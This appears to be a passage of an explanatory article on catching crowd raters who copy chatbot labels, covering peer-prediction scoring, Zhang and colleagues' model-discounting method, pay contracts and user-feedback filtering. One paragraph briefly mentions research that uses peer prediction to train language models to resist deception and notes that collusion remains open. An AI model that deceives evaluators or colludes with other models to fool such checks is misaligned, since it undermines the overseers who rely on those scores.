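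The table combines these examples and assumes that a careful person repeats 90% of their choices and a model 95%.

| Check | Coin flipper | Careful person | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 20 golden questions | 0.6% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Agrees with an expert | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| Repeats the same choice | 50% | 90% | 95% |

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores workers by how well their answers predict other workers' answers, so the requester does not need to know which answers are correct. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. In their version, the requester had to know in advance how workers' answers relate to one another, but in later versions the requester can estimate this from the answers to many similar questions.

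One of these, called correlated agreement, rewards workers for giving the same answer to the same question and penalises them for giving the same answer to different questions. The penalty matters when one answer is very common. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic and careful workers classify 90% of messages correctly. They agree with one another on 82% of messages, but a worker who always answers "not toxic" agrees with them on 86%. The score subtracts the rate of matching answers on different, randomly chosen messages. For the worker who always answers "not toxic", that rate is also 86%, so the score is zero. For careful workers it is only 76%, so they score 0.06.

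Correlated agreement fails when several workers use the same chatbot, because their answers match as if they had colluded. If the chatbot chooses A on half the questions, two workers who copy it agree 100% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones. Their score is the difference, 0.5. Two people who answer for themselves, also choose A half the time, and agree on 66% of questions would score only 0.16.

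Collusion is a problem for peer prediction more generally. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses the technique to evaluate and train language models and proves that it resists deception by one participant acting alone. The paper offers only initial results on collusion and calls for further research.

### Accounting for the model's answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt correlated agreement to discount whatever raters could have got from a chatbot. Their method works as follows:

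1. The requester has a model label the questions and groups them by its answer, for example those where it chose A and those where it chose B.
2. For each question a rater answered, the method randomly picks a second rater who also answered it, and adds a point if the two agree.
3. It then picks a different question from the same group that the second rater answered. It subtracts a point if the second rater's answer there matches the first rater's answer to the original question.
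4. It averages the points within each group and combines the groups in proportion to their size.

On questions with two possible answers, a rater's expected score within a group is therefore:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

On a longer scale, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict.

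Suppose that, in the group where the requester's model chose A, honest raters choose A on 70% of questions and agree with one another on the same question 66% of the time. On different questions they agree by chance 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so their score, the difference between the two rates, is 0.08. A copier who always chooses A agrees with an honest rater 70% of the time, whether they answered the same question or different ones, so the copier's score is zero.

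| Rater in this group | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every pair | 66% | 58% | 0.08 |
| Judges half, copies half | 68% | 64% | 0.04 |
| Copies every pair | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Plain agreement would have ranked these raters in almost the opposite order, with the full copier first and the honest rater third.

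Honest raters score above zero because they respond to differences between pairs that the model's label does not capture. For example, suppose the requester's model chose A on every pair in the group, but half are clear pairs, on which 90% of people choose A, and half are divided pairs, on which 50% do. Honest raters would choose A 70% of the time overall, and would agree with one another on 82% of the clear pairs and 50% of the divided ones, or 66% on average. Someone who copies the model cannot reproduce this pattern, because its label is the same for both kinds of pair.

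### When the method should work

A copier's chatbot will not always give the same answer as the requester's model. Suppose that, within this group, it chooses A on every clear pair but on only 80% of the divided ones. The copier's choices now carry some information about which pairs are clear, and their score rises to 0.04, which is still half the honest score.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees that depend on how much a copier's label still reveals once the requester's label is known. Under the stronger assumptions, the copier's label reveals almost nothing more about the true answer or another copier's label, so no way of cheating can beat honest work by more than a small margin.

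The weaker assumption allows some connection to remain, but requires the answers of two honest raters to be more closely related than those of a copier and an honest rater, or those of two copiers. This protects honest work only against what the paper calls naive strategies, in which a rater judges some questions honestly and copies or guesses on the rest.

To test the assumptions, the researchers had five models label the same questions three times. One set of labels stood in for the requester's labels, and the other two stood in for the labels of two copiers. The researchers used a preference dataset and 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic.

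The stronger assumptions failed because two sets of labels from one model usually remained related after accounting for the third set. The weaker assumption generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. The one exception was the preference data when GPT-4 produced all the labels. There, the remaining connection was 0.256 between two copiers and 0.225 between two people, on a scale where zero means no connection.

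Copiers would not necessarily score higher than honest raters in that case, because most of their peers may still be honest. In the running example, suppose raters score 0.09 each when two copiers are paired, 0.08 when two honest raters are paired, and 0.04 when a copier is paired with an honest rater. If 20% of raters copy, honest raters average 0.072 and copiers average 0.05. Copiers score higher on average once they make up more than about 44% of the group. The method would therefore protect requesters least on the projects where copying is most common.

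### The test on preference data

The preference dataset contains 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale. Two ordinary raters and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, labelled each one. Zhang and colleagues treated these labels as honest and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% submitted a model's labels, up to 20% guessed, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common label on 90% of questions. The researchers then scored every rater with five methods.

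They measured success with the AUC (area under the curve), here the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One of the comparison methods, expectation–maximisation (EM), estimates the correct answers and each rater's error rates by improving each in turn. Another counts agreement only on answers that differ from those of the requester's model.

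| Model that cheaters copied | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Agreement against the model | EM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new method was much better than the others only when cheaters copied GPT-4. Its results also varied less in that case. In the worst tenth of trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while the other methods scored no higher than 0.40 to 0.45, so in those trials they ranked cheaters above honest raters more often than not.

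For the four weaker models, EM did as well as the new method or better, probably because those models' answers differed from people's often enough for raters who copied them to stand out. The GPT-4 result is probably the most relevant to current projects, because GPT-4 was the most capable of the five and raters can now use chatbots that are more capable still. On the social media comments, though, the new method's advantage over the best alternative was only one or two hundredths when cheaters used GPT-4.

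An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing people. Suppose the scores of honest raters and cheaters form bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters would then catch about 43% of cheaters. In a project with 900 honest raters and 100 cheaters, this cut-off would flag 45 honest people and 43 cheaters.

The requester needs model labels for only some of the questions. With half the questions labelled, the method beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model. Labelling a fifth was sometimes enough when human and model labels differed clearly.

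### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated copiers used a model for every question, while real raters may use one only for long or difficult pairs. Some of the original Prolific raters may also have used chatbots, which would make the method look worse than it is because the test counted them as honest.

Requesters usually don't know which chatbot a rater uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring the rater once for each candidate model and keeping the lowest score, since a copier should do badly under at least one. This worked best in a test where cheaters chose between two models, but the requester had labels from both. When the requester used a different model from the copier's, many of the copier's labels remained closely related to human ones.

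The researchers argue that copying matters less if every cheater uses a different model, because their answers then vary and show up as outliers. But Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors among the leading current models, so cheaters who use different models may still give similar answers.

A rater can also combine a chatbot's view with their own. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which raters do better than they would by working honestly if they choose one option only when both they and the model favour it. The researchers think such strategies are too complicated to be common. But a rater could naturally mix the two views in a simpler way, by choosing an answer, asking a chatbot for a second opinion and sometimes changing their mind.

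Suppose this rater reads every answer but adopts the model's choice in half of all disagreements. Where the model chose A, the rater chooses A on 95% of clear pairs and 75% of divided ones. A second rater who reads and judges only half the pairs, and copies the model's choice on the rest, produces exactly the same percentages. Both raters score 0.04, and no analysis of these labels alone could distinguish them.

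The method can also penalise honest people. Someone whose tastes closely match the model's will choose A on nearly every pair in the group and score close to zero. Someone with unusual tastes can score even lower. An honest rater who chooses A on 50% of the clear pairs and 90% of the divided ones, the reverse of the majority's pattern, scores −0.08, below a full copier.

A requester who removed everyone with a low score would therefore lose honest minority views along with copied labels. The proofs assume that each question has a true answer and that raters see it more or less accurately. These assumptions suit toxicity labelling better than questions of taste, where two careful people can disagree and both be right. A low score is a better reason to have a rater label more pairs under supervision than to delete their work.

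### Paying for measured quality

A requester can also base pay on the results of checks. Liu and colleagues model a company that checks a sample of each rater's labels. They compare a bonus contract, which adds a fixed sum if the rater passes enough checks, with a linear contract, under which pay rises steadily with the share passed.

Both contracts leave the company worse off than if it could observe quality directly. The model assumes that raters dislike pay that depends partly on luck, so the company has to compensate them for the risk of failing checks despite careful work. More checks reduce this cost, and they do so faster under the linear contract:

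| Contract | Cost of imperfect monitoring shrinks like | Effect of going from 100 to 400 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 1/√(n log n) | Falls to about 44% |
| Linear | 1/n | Falls to 25% |

Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract improves faster than 1/n, where n is the number of checks. An earlier analysis favoured bonuses, but it let the worker choose among only a few fixed levels of effort. If a rater can slack off slightly, the company has to detect much smaller differences in quality.

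The amount of information one check gives about a rater's care also depends on the type of check. It equals c²/(1 − c²s²), where s is the share of pairs judged carefully and c is the constant from the agreement formula. In the earlier examples, c is 0.36 for an expert check and 0.8 for a repeated question. For a rater who is careful on 90% of pairs, one repeated question therefore gives about as much information as nine expert checks.

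This result holds only if raters must choose between working carefully and guessing. Suppose a linear contract pays $100 times the share of repeated questions that a rater answers the same way both times. On average, a rater who flips a coin earns $50, a careful rater earns $90, and a rater who copies a chatbot's answers earns $95 with almost no effort. Under a bonus contract that requires 18 consistent answers out of 20, the careful rater gets the bonus 68% of the time and the copier 92%. Both contracts would give an honest rater a new reason to use a chatbot.

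The company could instead base pay on Zhang and colleagues' score, which favours honest raters in the running example. But the score is noisy. With one peer and one comparison question for each pair, a rater would need to label about 260 pairs before the expected gap between 0.08 and zero was twice the standard error. Raters in the preference dataset labelled about 180 on average. Averaging over more peers would reduce the noise, but linking pay to the score would still reduce pay for people with unusual tastes.

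### Ordinary users as raters

Companies can also collect comparisons from the people who use their chatbots. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two replies and asks which they prefer. Users know what they wanted from their question, and unlike paid raters, they earn nothing by finishing sooner. But they may click carelessly, and a company can't easily test them with repeated questions or questions with known answers, because users write their own questions.

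Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's reply more often than a careless one:

chance of choosing the stronger model = 0.5 + attentiveness × (m − 0.5)

Here m is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. If m is 74% and a user chooses the stronger model 62% of the time, the estimated attentiveness is (0.62 − 0.50)/(0.74 − 0.50), or 50%.

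The company has to know m, because a 60% preference for the stronger model could come from fully attentive users who prefer it 60% of the time or from mostly careless users who would always prefer it if they paid attention. Cai and Li suggest having staff or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate m. A version of EM is then used to estimate how attentiveness varies across users and, from that, how attentive each person is.

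The main experiment simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, and trained a policy directly on their preferences. In four settings, this filtering raised the policy's win rate against its starting point by one to six percentage points. When both replies came from the same model, filtering made no difference to the win rate, because attentive and careless users had the same 50% chance of choosing either source.

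A reward model supplied the attentive choices in these simulations, so the experiment treated a consistent model as the ideal user. The method would probably make the same mistake with a real user who copied a chatbot's choices. If the chatbot picked the stronger model's reply 86% of the time when attentive people picked it 74% of the time, the method would estimate the user's attentiveness at 150%, cap it at 100%, and keep all their labels.

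Ordinary users have little reason to copy a chatbot's choices, which is the best protection against it. Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive feedback with credit points or badges. If the points were worth money, some users would have the same reason as paid raters to let a chatbot choose, and this method would rank them among the most attentive.
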